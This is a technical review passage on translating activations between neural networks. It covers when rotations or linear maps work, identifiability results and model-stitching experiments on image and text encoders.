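### Whether these coordinates carry useful information

Massive activations carry almost no information about the input, but the decoder may depend on them. Sun, Chen and colleagues set the four massive values in LLaMA2-7B to zero at the layer where they first appear. Average accuracy on five question-answering and reasoning tests fell from 69% to 37%. Setting the values to their averages instead left accuracy unchanged.

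Owen and colleagues repeated the experiment on more models and found that the first result doesn't always hold. Setting massive activations to zero raised perplexity (lower means better prediction) on Wikipedia text from 5 to about 9,000 in LLaMA-2-7B and to 26 million in Mistral-7B, but only from 4.9 to 5.3 in Falcon-2-11B and from 6.1 to 6.2 in Phi-4. They found no reliable way to predict which models would fail. Replacing the values with averages, computed separately for first tokens and other tokens, had almost no effect.

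A stitched language model should therefore not receive zeros in these positions. If the target uses a beginning-of-sequence token, one can store that token's vector once and insert it unchanged, using the map only for the other tokens. The vector is always the same because a left-to-right language model computes it without using any of the text that follows.

Outlier features, by contrast, vary with the input. *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency* (Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues, 2022) links them to how often tokens occur. *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) finds that in the last layer they push a model towards predicting common words, which is a sensible default. Removing very few of them significantly affected performance. With only these coordinates left, the models predicted just a few very common tokens. However, Timkey and van Schijndel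 found in four older models that the coordinates that dominate cosine similarity are not those that most affect the model's predictions. A coordinate's variance is therefore a poor guide to how much the decoder depends on it.

In November 2026, Murphy and Brostow tested whether removing extreme directions improves a rotation between language models. Each vector they translated was the direction to move a layer's activations to make a certain word more likely. Removing each model's top ten directions lowered the cosine similarity between translated and true vectors by 0.016 on held-out words at mid-depth. Whitening each space instead raised the similarity by 0.095.

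The result favours rescaling over deletion, but it isn't a strong test of outlier coordinates, because these vectors rarely have any. Murphy and Brostow counted a coordinate as an outlier if its variance was more than ten times the median and it dominated one of the principal directions. At mid-depth, only one of the 17 models had such a coordinate in the vectors used for translation, while five had one in their ordinary activations. So in most models, the ten deleted directions were just those with the most variance, not outliers, and deleting them would probably hurt translation a little. Repeating the comparison on the ordinary activations of the five models with outliers would test the effect of outliers directly.

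## What must be true of two networks for a simple map to work

The formulas in the earlier sections return a matrix for any two sets of anchors, even if the networks have nothing in common. The accuracy of the best map depends on the networks themselves. For a rotation, there is an exact condition that involves only the dot products within each space.

### The condition for an exact rotation

A rotation that carries every source vector exactly onto its target exists if and only if both networks give the same dot products:

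xᵢ·xⱼ = yᵢ·yⱼ for every pair of inputs i and j, including i = j

The condition is necessary because rotations preserve dot products. To see that it is also sufficient, take any weighted sum of source vectors. Its squared length is

‖Σ aᵢxᵢ‖² = Σ aᵢaⱼ (xᵢ·xⱼ)

The right-hand side contains only dot products, so Σ aᵢyᵢ has the same length. If two weighted sums of source vectors are equal, their difference has length zero. The difference between the matching target sums then also has length zero, so those sums are equal too. The map from Σ aᵢxᵢ to Σ aᵢyᵢ is therefore well defined. It is linear and preserves length, and we can extend it to a rotation of the whole space by pairing the directions the source vectors don't span with those the target vectors don't span.

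Centring both sets of vectors first allows for a shift between them, and requiring the dot products to be proportional instead of equal allows for a change of overall size.

The condition for an exact linear map is much weaker. Whenever a weighted sum of source vectors is zero, the sum of the corresponding target vectors with the same weights must also be zero. If the source vectors are linearly independent, their weighted sum is zero only when every weight is zero, so an exact linear map exists for any targets. A perfect linear fit on fewer anchors than dimensions is therefore no evidence that the networks are related.

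### When dot products agree only approximately

Dot products in two real networks never match exactly. Let δ be the root-mean-square difference between xᵢ·xⱼ and yᵢ·yⱼ over all K² pairs, with d dimensions in both spaces. Maystre and colleagues prove that the best rotation R then satisfies

(1/K) Σ‖yᵢ − Rxᵢ‖² ≤ √(2d) · δ

For vectors of length one, the squared error is 2 minus twice the cosine similarity, so the bound also guarantees a minimum average similarity. With d = 768:

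| δ | Mean squared error at most | Average cosine similarity at least |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.04 | 0.98 |
| 0.01 | 0.39 | 0.80 |
| 0.05 | 1.96 | 0.02 |

A δ of 0.05 guarantees almost nothing in 768 dimensions. Dot products between random unit vectors there have a typical size of 1/√768, or 0.036, so two unrelated sets of such vectors have a δ of about √(2/768), or 0.051. For these sets the bound is exactly 2, which is the mean squared distance between unrelated unit vectors. A value of δ is therefore hard to interpret without the value for shuffled pairs.

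The proof compares the two tables of dot products, G_X and G_Y, each with K rows and K columns.

1. Let √G_X be the symmetric matrix with no negative eigenvalues whose square is G_X. Its columns have the same dot products as the source vectors, so they are a rotated copy of the source cloud. The same goes for √G_Y and the target.
2. For non-negative numbers, (a − b)² ≤ |a² − b²|. Powers and Størmer proved a version for matrices, which Kittaneh extended. If s₁, s₂, … are the singular values of √G_X − √G_Y, it gives Σsⱼ⁴ ≤ K²δ².
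3. Each square root has rank at most d, so at most 2d of the sⱼ are nonzero. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives Σsⱼ² ≤ √(2d) · √(Σsⱼ⁴) ≤ √(2d) · Kδ.
4. Σsⱼ² is the total squared distance between the two rotated copies. The best rotation does at least as well, and dividing by K gives the bound.

A one-dimensional example shows that no better bound of this form exists. Let the source points be 1 and 1 and the targets 1 and −1. Each point's dot product with itself is 1 in both sets, but the dot product between the two points is 1 in the source and −1 in the target, so δ = √2 and the bound is 2. The only "rotations" of a line are leaving it alone and flipping it. Either one maps one point correctly and misses the other by 2, so the mean squared error is 2, equal to the bound.

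Tu and colleagues (2016) and Arias-Castro and colleagues (2020) proved earlier bounds that depend on the source's narrowest direction. If v is the mean squared coordinate along that direction, their bound on the mean squared error is δ²/v, up to a constant. Maystre and colleagues say this bound grows with the number of points, but that is true only if the smallest singular value of the source matrix stays fixed, and it normally grows as points are added. For unit vectors spread evenly over 768 dimensions, v is 1/768, and a δ of 0.01 gives 0.08 times the constant, which may well be tighter than the newer bound's 0.39. The newer bound is more useful for real activations, which barely vary in some directions. If v is a hundred times smaller, the older bound rises to 7.7 times the constant, while the error of the best rotation between unit vectors can't exceed 2. Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams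 (2024) proved a result similar to the newer bound for centred vectors only, but the translation procedure centres both spaces, so this restriction doesn't matter here.

Maystre and colleagues tested 21 pairs of text-embedding models and found errors well below the bound. The errors grew with the difference in dot products at roughly the rate expected from the theory.

### Fitted points and new points

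The bound applies to the points used to fit the rotation, and a rotation can fit those points fairly well even when they are paired at random. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* reports the quantity ρ from the section on solving for the map, which measures how well the rotated source agrees with the target. For vectors that steer language models towards particular words, ρ was 0.77 in late layers and still 0.40 when the words were randomly shuffled. With the best scale factor, these values correspond to an R² of 0.59 and 0.16 on the fitted words, but a rotation fitted on shuffled words has no predictive value for other words.

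Because the bound doesn't depend on K, it also applies to the whole population of inputs. A small δ over that population guarantees that some rotation works well on average for new inputs, but finding that rotation may take more than a few hundred anchors. In text-retrieval tests by Maystre and colleagues, the gains from more anchors levelled off only after about 10,000 documents.

A quick check before fitting a map is to compute δ on a large random sample of inputs and compare it with δ after shuffling one network's vectors. If the two values are close, the bound gives no reason to expect a good rotation. A linear map might still work, since it can correct differences between the networks' dot products that arise because one network stretches some directions.

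### What cross-entropy training determines

Two networks' dot products might agree because training largely determines them. Identifiability theory studies how far a model's outputs determine its internals. *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (Roeder, Metz and Kingma, 2020) applies it to networks that end in a softmax. Such a network turns an input x into a last-layer vector f(x), each possible output y has a vector g(y), and the probability of y is proportional to exp(f(x)·g(y)). Language models and most image classifiers have this form, and they usually learn by minimising cross-entropy, a loss that penalises low probabilities for the correct output.

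Suppose two such networks, (f, g) and (f′, g′), assign the same probabilities for every input. For any two outputs a and b,

log [p(a|x) / p(b|x)] = f(x)·(g(a) − g(b))

The left-hand side is the same for both networks, so the right-hand side must be too. Choose d pairs of outputs and put the differences g(a) − g(b) in the columns of a matrix L, and those of the other network in L′. Then

L′ᵀ f′(x) = Lᵀ f(x)

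If both matrices are invertible, f′(x) = (L′ᵀ)⁻¹Lᵀ f(x). One invertible matrix, the same for every input, connects the two last layers.

The matrices can be invertible only if there are at least d + 1 possible outputs. GPT-2 easily meets this requirement, with about 50,000 tokens and far fewer dimensions. An image classifier with 10 classes and 512 features fails it because its ten output vectors have at most nine independent differences. The class probabilities therefore don't depend on at least 503 of the feature directions, and two such classifiers can differ in those directions even if their probabilities match.

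The theorem gives a linear map rather than a rotation because the outputs depend only on f(x)·g(y). Doubling one feature of f and halving the same feature of g changes the angles between the vectors f(x) but leaves every probability unchanged. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2026) reaches the same conclusion for next-token prediction, which determines a language model's last layer at best up to an invertible linear map.

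Real networks never have identical outputs, so Roeder and colleagues tested how close their layers come to being linearly related. They trained pairs of networks to match the upper and lower parts of CIFAR-10 images. The last layers became more linearly related with more training, more data and larger networks. They also compared four sizes of GPT-2 on about 2,000 sentences, and the last layers were much more correlated than the three earlier layers they tried. This fits the theorem, which covers only the last layer, although the theorem assumes equal widths and the four models' widths differ. The GPT-2 result gives less support to stitching and steering, which usually use middle layers.

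### Objectives that leave only a rotation

Roeder and colleagues compare two trained networks with each other. *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process* (2024) notes that identifiability theorems usually compare a network with the latent variables, the hidden quantities that generated the data. These theorems also matter for translation, because if two networks each recover the same latent variables up to a rotation, they differ from each other by a rotation.

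Zimmermann, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Learning Inverts the Data Generating Process*, prove a result of this kind for contrastive learning. This method trains an encoder to give similar vectors to related inputs, such as two crops of one photograph, and dissimilar vectors to unrelated ones. The related inputs form a positive pair. The proof assumes the following:

- The latent vectors z are spread uniformly over a sphere.
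- Given z, the probability density of its partner z̃ in a positive pair is proportional to exp(κ z·z̃), for some constant κ.
- Different latent vectors always produce different inputs.
- The encoder produces vectors of fixed length with as many dimensions as z, and can represent the true distribution of partners.
- Training reaches the minimum of the loss, with infinitely many unrelated examples.

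In this limit, the loss measures the mismatch between the true distribution of partners and the one that the encoder's dot products imply. The loss reaches its minimum only when the encoder's dot products are proportional to those of the latent vectors. By the condition at the start of this section, the encoder's output is then a rotation of z times a constant. For latent variables that fill a convex region, such as a box, a modified loss gives an affine relation instead. Zimmermann and colleagues report that the relation stayed close to affine even in experiments that badly violated the assumptions about the data.

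Balestriero and LeCun study a related method, the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which also pulls positive pairs together. Instead of pushing unrelated inputs apart, it adds a term that stops the encoder from giving every input the same vector. In the version they analyse most fully, this term whitens the output, so a linear map between two such outputs cannot stretch them. If outputs x and y both have covariance I and y = Ax, then AAᵀ = I, so A is a rotation.

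Their main theorem covers encoders trained separately on different kinds of data, such as images and text, that depict the same set of world states. If the positive pairs link the same states in both kinds of data, and the training problem has only one solution up to rotation, the encoders agree up to a rotation. This is because an image and a caption that each determine the state are two labels for it, so both encoders solve the same problem.

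The argument depends mainly on the uniqueness assumption. Balestriero and LeCun describe a graph in which positive pairs link world states. The encoder's k features are the graph's k leading eigenvectors (apart from a constant one), and they are unique up to rotation if a gap separates the k-th eigenvalue from the next. Li objects that if both members of every positive pair show the same state, the graph links no two different states. All its eigenvalues are then 1, so there is no gap, and every white function of the state is an optimal encoder.

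An example with three equally likely states and one feature shows the consequence:

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder A | 1.22 | −1.22 | 0 |
| Encoder B | 0.71 | 0.71 | −1.41 |

Both encoders have mean zero and variance one, and each encoder assigns the same value to both members of a pair, so both are optimal. But their outputs are uncorrelated, so the best affine map from A to B always predicts B's mean.

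Li's objection applies to the simplest reading of the paper's motivating case, two observations of one scene. It doesn't make the theorem false, because the theorem's formal statement allows pairs that link different but related states. Balestriero and LeCun acknowledge that their caption experiments fall outside the theorem, since a caption describes only part of a photograph and so doesn't determine the whole state. The experiments still show that training on different descriptions of one scene brings text and image encoders closer together. To test whether the encoders agree up to a rotation, Balestriero and LeCun fitted one on about 1,000 captioned photographs and tried it on 1,000 others. With the image encoder DINOv2, the right caption came first for 24.6% of the photographs when the text encoder had trained on different descriptions of one scene, and for 13.3% when it had trained on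 parts of single captions. Chance is 0.1%, so the rotation captures part of the relationship between the encoders, but they are far from being exactly a rotation apart.

### Why normalisation layers are not enough

Language models are trained with cross-entropy, which allows their activations to differ by any invertible linear map. Yet rotations often translate between models almost as well as general linear maps do. Murphy and Brostow examine normalisation layers as a possible reason.

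Without normalisation, one could multiply a transformer's activation vectors by any invertible matrix M, adjust the weights that write to them, and undo M in the weights that read them. The model's outputs would stay the same but the angles between its activations would change, so comparing angles across models would be meaningless.

RMSNorm, a common normalisation layer, rules this out by rescaling every vector h to the same length:

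n(h) = √d · h / ‖h‖

Suppose M doubles the first of two coordinates. The vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) keep their directions, so normalisation makes them the same as before. A matrix in the next layer that undoes M must therefore leave both unchanged, and only the identity does. But M sends (1, 1) to (2, 1), which points along (0.89, 0.45) instead of (0.71, 0.71). The identity doesn't correct this, so no single matrix can undo M. In general, a matrix can undo M after normalisation only if ‖Mh‖/‖h‖ is the same for every h, which requires M to be a rotation times a constant.

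LayerNorm also subtracts the average of the vector's coordinates, so the vector can change along the direction (1, 1, …, 1) without affecting the layers that read it. ReLU is looser than either, since its neurons can still be reordered or rescaled. Standard scaling removes differences in scale, so two ReLU layers that differ only in the order and scale of their neurons differ by a rotation after scaling, but generally not before.

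These results fix the angles within one model, but a second model may have different angles. For example, the vectors for "cat" and "dog" may be 30° apart in one language model and 60° apart in another. Both are legitimate models, even though normalisation prevents anyone from rewriting either one with the other's angle.

If two models of equal width had identical outputs, normalisation would be enough to make the map between their last-layer vectors a rotation. By Roeder and colleagues' theorem, a matrix A would connect these vectors. RMSNorm gives them all the same length, if we count its learned gains as part of g, so A would have to preserve the length of every one. With sufficiently varied inputs, only a rotation does that. However, separately trained models don't have identical outputs, and the argument doesn't extend to middle layers.

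Murphy and Brostow also tested the role of normalisation by replacing LayerNorm in a small image classifier with Dynamic Tanh, which squashes each coordinate separately. The rotation's performance relative to ridge regression didn't fall. They conjecture, but don't test, that models learn similar relations among concepts because they learn from the same world, which would make the models' dot products agree. Their measurements show only partial agreement. The correlation between two models' cosine similarities for the same held-out concepts ranged from 0.24 to 0.77, depending on the kinds of model.

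### How the assumptions fail

Networks trained on different data learn different probabilities or link different inputs, so the theorems no longer apply exactly. For white encoders, Balestriero and LeCun show that the root-mean-square error after the best rotation is at most a constant times the difference between the two graphs of positive pairs, divided by the eigenvalue gap. In 300 randomly generated worlds, the error never exceeded 18% of this bound. Because the gap is in the denominator, a small difference in data can mix directions whose eigenvalues are close together, while directions with well-separated eigenvalues are preserved.

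Real image encoders showed a mild version of this effect. DINOv2, whose training uses crops, shared 14.4% of its ten nearest neighbours with an encoder trained on crops of single video frames and 13.2% with one trained on different frames of the same clip. The difference was small but appeared in all three training runs.

**Finite training.** Roeder and colleagues' proof needs equal outputs, and nearly equal outputs are not always good enough. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, construct pairs of models whose outputs become as close as one likes while their last layers stay far from any linear relation. Each input's vector lies close to the vector of its correct output. The second model rearranges these clusters, so that different outputs become neighbours. Lengthening the output vectors makes both models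 more confident:

| Length of the output vectors | KL divergence between the outputs | Mean correlation between matched directions |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.8866 | 0.0006 |
| 9 | 0.0369 | 0.0004 |
| 18 | 0.0001 | 0.0010 |

KL divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ, and it is zero if they are equal. It gives little weight to outputs to which both models assign very low probability. If one model gives a wrong answer a probability of one in ten thousand and the other gives it one in a hundred million, the difference adds little to the divergence. But the logarithms of those probabilities, which appear in the proof and determine where the vectors lie, differ by 9.2.

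Nielsen and colleagues found something similar in practice. Two CIFAR-10 classifiers had test losses of 1.19 and 1.18, but one placed truck images between automobiles and ships, while the other placed them between automobiles and horses. The mean correlation between matched directions was 0.55. This pair is weaker evidence than the construction because the classifiers' outputs differed considerably (a divergence of about 1.1). The classifiers also had only two features, which forces ten classes to line up around a circle. With nine or more features, all the clusters can be equally far apart, and then any rearrangement of their centres is a rotation.

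Two networks must have similar last layers if they are close enough by a stricter measure, which compares log-probabilities, including those of unlikely outputs. In small synthetic tasks, wider networks were closer to each other by this measure and had more similar last layers. However, the CIFAR-10 classifiers were too far apart for the guarantee to imply any similarity.

**Curved relations.** The source can determine the target completely even when no affine map relates them. If a source feature x is spread evenly between −1 and 1 and the target feature is x², the two are uncorrelated, and the best affine map has an R² of 0. In the three-state example, too, a lookup table would translate encoder A into encoder B perfectly. Nielsen and colleagues describe identifiability for intermediate layers as an open problem, so there is no general theoretical reason to expect affine relations there.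 One can test for curvature by fitting a small nonlinear network on plenty of anchors. If it is clearly more accurate than a well-tuned ridge map on held-out inputs, the relation is curved, and adding anchors won't close the gap.

**Features that only one network has.** A photograph and its caption each have details that the other usually lacks, such as the camera angle or the choice of words. Balestriero and LeCun prove that each feature an encoder uses for such details makes the map less accurate. Let φ measure, from 0 to 1, how much of a white encoder's k features the shared scene explains. The best rotation from one white encoder to another then has a squared error of at least 2k(1 − φ), where φ is the smaller of the two encoders' values.

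They estimated φ with 32 features for three text encoders trained on the same Flickr captions, then measured the error of the best rotation from each encoder to DINOv2. Unrelated encoders would have an error of 64.

| Training of the text encoder | φ | Lowest possible error | Measured error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different captions of one photograph as positive pairs | 0.804 | 12.6 | 33.5 |
| Parts of a single caption as positive pairs | 0.655 | 22.1 | 39.4 |
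| Next-token prediction | 0.608 | 25.1 | 40.3 |

The errors follow the predicted order, but all three are well above the minimum, so caption wording can't be the only obstacle. Even the best encoder's error corresponds to a ρ of 0.48, or an R² of 0.23 with the best scale factor.

Unmatched features lower the R² of a rotation more than that of least squares. Suppose 8 of a white source's 32 features describe only the wording of captions. No linear map can then predict more than 24 of the target's 32 directions, so least squares has an R² of at most 0.75. A rotation also can't discard the 8 caption features, which add as much error as the missing directions do, so its R² is at most 0.50.

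## How accurate the maps are between image and text encoders

The most detailed evidence on image and text encoders comes from the 2023 experiments of Maiorca and colleagues, which Maiorca's 2026 thesis restates with more cautious commentary. They downloaded seven pretrained image encoders (four versions of the vision transformer ViT, two convolutional networks, and the image half of CLIP) and seven pretrained text encoders (two versions of BERT, four related language models, and the text half of CLIP), and left them all unchanged.

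For each dataset and encoder, they trained and froze a linear support vector machine, a classifier that separates classes with flat boundaries. They then ran each classifier on activations translated from the other encoders, with five runs per pair. They chose the anchors at random and used about as many as the activations had dimensions.

| Dataset | Classifier's own encoder | No translation | Relative | Affine | Linear | L-ortho | Ortho |
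|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.95 | 0.16 | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| CIFAR-100, fine | 0.76 | 0.07 | 0.30 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| MNIST | 0.96 | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| TREC | 0.87 | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.79 |
| DBpedia | 0.78 | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.66 |

The best map loses 0.02 on CIFAR-10 and MNIST but 0.12 on DBpedia, a set of encyclopedia entries sorted by category. Relative representations need classifiers trained specially for them, yet still score lower than every direct map on all nine datasets.

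Without translation, accuracy on the fine CIFAR-100 classes averaged 0.07, compared with 0.01 for guessing. The standard deviation was 0.21, which suggests that a few pairs worked well and the rest not at all. Five of the image encoders have 768 dimensions, giving 20 ordered pairs that can be tested without translation. If two of those scored about 0.7 and the others at chance, the mean and standard deviation would be close to the reported ones. These two pairs are most likely the two directions between two versions of ViT that differ in image size and probably started from the same pretrained weights, and so kept the same coordinates. They would make up only 2 of the 42 translated pairs, too few to raise the average accuracy with translation much.

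### How close the relation is to a rotation

Maiorca and colleagues concluded in 2023 that the encoders differ mostly by a rotation, partly because ortho, the narrowest family of maps, did as well as affine, the broadest. Both scored 0.77 on average over all nine datasets, compared with 0.82 for classifiers used with their own encoders. The linear map scored 0.72 and l-ortho 0.69.

These scores show that a rotation of the standardised activations preserves most of what the classifiers use, which may be a small part of the space. A linear classifier for ten classes depends on at most 45 of the 768 directions, even with a separate boundary between every pair of classes, so errors in the other 723 don't affect its predictions. The fine version of CIFAR-100 is a stricter test because it has 100 classes. The rotation lost only 0.05 on it and beat the affine map by 0.03.

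They also argue that the least-squares matrix must have been almost orthogonal already, because replacing it with the nearest orthogonal matrix hardly lowered accuracy. The thesis limits this claim to most datasets, because accuracy fell by 0.17 on TREC and 0.08 on MNIST. The argument is weak on the other datasets too. With about as many anchors as dimensions, the least-squares matrix contains a lot of noise. The replacement sets all its singular values to 1, which can remove noise as well as signal, so accuracy could stay the same because the two effects cancel. The singular values of a map fitted on many more anchors would be better evidence, since those of an orthogonal matrix all equal 1.

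The Procrustes rotation still scored 0.79 on TREC and 0.91 on MNIST, the two exceptions. The affine map beat it by 0.03 on both datasets, so some stretching probably helps.

With small neural networks as decoders, MNIST gave the same pattern, with scores of 0.92 for affine, 0.88 for ortho, 0.87 for linear and 0.74 for l-ortho. The TREC results with these decoders are less useful because the networks scored only 0.41 on their own encoders' activations, compared with 0.87 for the support vector machines.

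### Why the affine fit beat the linear one

The affine map scored 0.02 to 0.08 higher than the linear one on every dataset, although both have the same optimum on centred anchors. This is probably because gradient descent stopped early and so acted as a regulariser (see the section on solving for the map). The images rebuilt in the two autoencoder experiments support this inference, as do the translated activations.

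The table gives the squared error of the rebuilt images.

| Dataset | Affine, 1,000 anchors | Linear, 1,000 anchors | Affine, 500 anchors | Linear, 500 anchors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.11 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.16 |

With 1,000 anchors, the maps are nearly equal. With 500, the linear map's error is roughly three to six times the affine map's.

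The linear map's classification scores also varied more than the affine map's, with a standard deviation of 0.25 compared with 0.12 on TREC, and 0.08 compared with 0.01 on MNIST. Least squares would behave this way when the number of anchors is close to the number of dimensions.

If this explanation is right, the affine scores are those of a regularised linear map. Since affine and ortho tie, a rotation would then have no general advantage over such a map on these tasks, only over plain least squares with too few anchors.

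### From news text to photographs

To translate between text and images, Maiorca and colleagues used the articles and photographs of N24News. They trained a topic classifier on each encoder's activations, fitted rotations on 2,000 anchors, and stitched every encoder to the other encoders' classifiers. The language models BERT (cased), RoBERTa and XLM-RoBERTa did better as sources than the image encoders. The 2023 paper made this claim about language models in general, and the thesis limits it to these three.

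Maiorca suggests that the language models learned from more general data. A simpler explanation is that an article's words usually reveal its topic better than its photograph does. That would also explain why some image classifiers improved when given translated text.

Matching individual items can reveal errors that topic classification misses, because articles can be sorted by topic even if the map transfers little else. In Balestriero and LeCun's caption test, which used different encoders, the best rotation ranked the right caption first for only about a quarter of the photographs.

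Maystre and colleagues (2025) tested rotations on three CLIP models and a SigLIP model, whose text and image encoders were trained together to share one space. The models' text and image vectors still form separate clusters, which makes it hard to search a collection that mixes text and images. On four such collections, rotating one kind of vector towards the other improved search results for nearly all models. Rotating and then centring worked best overall and consistently beat centring alone, the best earlier method.

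Centering alone can't align two spaces that vary in different directions. For example, suppose one network gives two inputs the vectors (1, −ε) and (1, ε), while another gives them (−ε, 1) and (ε, 1). Centering turns the first pair into (0, −ε) and (0, ε) and the second into (−ε, 0) and (ε, 0), so the pairs still lie along different axes. Swapping the axes, which is an orthogonal map, aligns them perfectly.

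### Autoencoders

Maiorca and colleagues' main autoencoder experiment used pairs of networks that differed only in their random seed. With 1,000 anchors, the affine map came slightly closer to the true activations than the linear map or the rotation on every dataset. The rebuilt images hardly differed, with the rotation's reconstruction error at most 0.01 higher than the affine map's. Leaving out the translation gave errors of 0.14 to 0.40. The thesis concludes that the relation between such spaces is broader than a rotation, but most of the difference evidently has little effect on the decoders' output.

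Lähner and Moeller's *On the Direct Alignment of Latent Spaces*, also from 2023, found a clearer advantage for linear maps. It compared a linear map with a rigid one (a rotation plus a shift) between autoencoders trained on MNIST. The table shows how much each map raised the reconstruction error above that of an ordinary autoencoder.

| Dimensions | Anchors | Rigid, anchors only | Linear, anchors only | Rigid, whole training set | Linear, whole training set |
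|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 38% | 8% | 37% | 7% |
| 50 | 200 | 14% | 3% | 13% | 2% |
| 100 | 300 | 9% | 1% | 7% | 1% |

Fitting the rigid map on the whole training set hardly improved it, so a shortage of anchors didn't cause its error. The results may differ from those of Maiorca and colleagues partly because their rotation acts on standardised features, which lets the complete map correct differences in scale that a rigid map can't. The MNIST results also come from only three repetitions, and at 50 dimensions a single autoencoder caused much of the rigid map's error.

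Lähner and Moeller also tried a small nonlinear network in place of the linear map. Trained on the whole training set, it did better than the linear map in 2 and 10 dimensions but not in 30 or more, so the relation between very low-dimensional spaces seems to be slightly nonlinear. With only a few hundred anchors, it did much worse than the linear map in the higher-dimensional spaces.

Translation was harder between different architectures. In a Fashion-MNIST experiment connecting a convolutional autoencoder to a fully connected one, with 100 dimensions and 200 anchors, the linear map gave about three times the error of the target autoencoder on its own. The rigid map gave six times the error in one direction and sixteen in the other. A rigid map is therefore a poor default for image decoders when the architectures differ.

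### Retraining and text search

In the film-recommender experiment of Maystre and colleagues, the rotation did better than least squares, even though noise in the least-squares fit should have been small. The vectors have only eight dimensions, and each retrained model shared more than 8,000 anchor films with the first.

One test covered the 5,000 films with the most ratings. For each film, it measured how many of the 100 most similar films in the retrained model were still in the top 100 when the film's translated vector was compared with the first model's vectors. The rotation did best of all the methods that were tried. But the test favours it, because the correct list comes from the retrained model's dot products, which a rotation preserves.

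Predicting genres with the first model's classifiers doesn't favour the rotation in this way, but the rotation still beat least squares. Three methods that change the training itself, for example by starting from the old vectors, did better than both. They even did better than retraining the classifiers on the new vectors, so they must have improved the vectors as well as aligning them.

The recommender's loss does not guarantee that successive models differ by a rotation. The chosen settings put no penalty on vector length, so, as with softmax outputs, stretching the film vectors and correspondingly shrinking the user vectors leaves the loss unchanged. The success of rotations here is an empirical finding about what training produces.

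They tested text search by embedding the documents with one model and the queries with another, for every combination of seven models on three collections. They fitted each rotation on 10,000 documents and padded the vectors with zeros where dimensions differed. Search across models failed almost completely without a map. Rotations made it possible to switch to a stronger query model, which could improve the results on two of the three collections without recomputing the document vectors. The newest model, Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, came out in June 2025, so rotations also work on encoders newer than those in the 2023 study.

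The rotation usually beat least squares, most clearly when the query model was stronger than the document model, but least squares sometimes won when the query model was weaker. With at least about ten anchors per dimension, noise again seems too small to explain the difference. Maystre and colleagues suggest that a rotation keeps information from the stronger model that least squares discards.

Another possible reason is that the maps were fitted on documents but applied to queries, which are usually shorter and worded differently. Least squares can badly distort directions that vary little among documents, while a rotation preserves all lengths. The comparison didn't include ridge regression, which might have reduced that distortion.

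### Whether a working stitch means that two networks are similar

Two networks can be stitched together with high accuracy even when they have almost nothing in common. In *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) trained stitching layers on class labels to connect very different sources to image classifiers. Stitching worked between a network that had learned only colours and one that had learned only the shapes of digits. A network trained on the photograph collection ImageNet, stitched to the last layer of a birdsong classifier, sorted ten kinds of photographs with 88% accuracy. The birdsong classifier scored 78% on its own task.

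The paper's most extreme test used no source network. It used artificial activations, generated by choosing a random centre for each class and adding noise. With a stitching layer in front of its third block, an ImageNet classifier sorted these activations into their classes with 97% accuracy, which rose to 100% when the stitching layer was placed in later layers. The classifier's accuracy on photographs was 76%. Stitching to the first two blocks gave accuracy below 5%.

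Smith and colleagues attribute these results to clustering. If the source places each class in a tight cluster, the stitching layer only has to send each cluster to a region that the decoder assigns to the right class. A linear map can usually do this, because a moderate number of cluster centres in a high-dimensional space are almost always linearly independent. Accuracy fell when they added more noise to the clusters in an MNIST version of the test.

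Closed-form maps avoid part of this problem because the fit uses neither the labels nor the decoder. In *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, Balogh and Jelasity (2024) compared the two approaches on ten ResNet-18 networks and ten small vision transformers, all trained on CIFAR-10. They checked how often a layer's best match in its own network was itself, and how often its best match in another network was the layer at the same depth.

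| Method | Same network, ResNet | Same network, transformer | Other network, ResNet | Other network, transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stitch trained on labels, by accuracy | 64% | 24% | 35% | 10% |
| Least-squares stitch, by accuracy | 100% | 100% | 66% | 12% |
| Least-squares stitch, by activation error | 100% | 100% | 93% | 25% |
| Guessing | 12.5% | 8% | 12.5% | 8% |

Label-trained stitches often made a layer appear more similar to a different layer than to itself. Balogh and Jelasity trained detectors for unusual activations and concluded that such stitches tend to produce activations the target network would not normally have, as Hernandez and colleagues had suspected. Least squares did much better on ResNets, especially when judged by activation error, but between transformers its accuracy score was barely better than guessing. Most of the encoders in the 2023 experiments are transformers,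 so their stitching accuracy is weak evidence about which layers correspond.

The problem remains when a map is fitted directly to activations if the researcher can choose the pairs. Smith and colleagues matched pictures of clothes with pictures of digits so that their activations lined up as well as possible, then trained a map to minimise the squared distance between matched activations. With this map, the digit decoder turned clothes into digit-like images. Maiorca and colleagues could not choose the pairs in their tests within one kind of data, because both encoders processed the same inputs.

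The clustering objection still applies to the classification scores, since two encoders that had only their class groupings in common could also score well. Shuffling the target anchors within each class would test this. If accuracy stayed the same, the map would be transferring little more than class membership.

*Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) shows that the error after stitching has an upper limit that depends on kernel alignment, a measure of how well two networks agree on which inputs are similar. Networks that agree closely should therefore stitch well. The result doesn't imply that networks that stitch well must agree closely, so it is compatible with the successful stitches from random clusters.

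*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) trained stitches in both directions between pairs of networks and found that some pairs worked much better in one direction than the other. It recommends testing both directions before calling two networks similar. Its similarity scores were highest for affine maps, then rotations with a scale factor, then plain rotations, as expected when each family contains the next and the fits are good.

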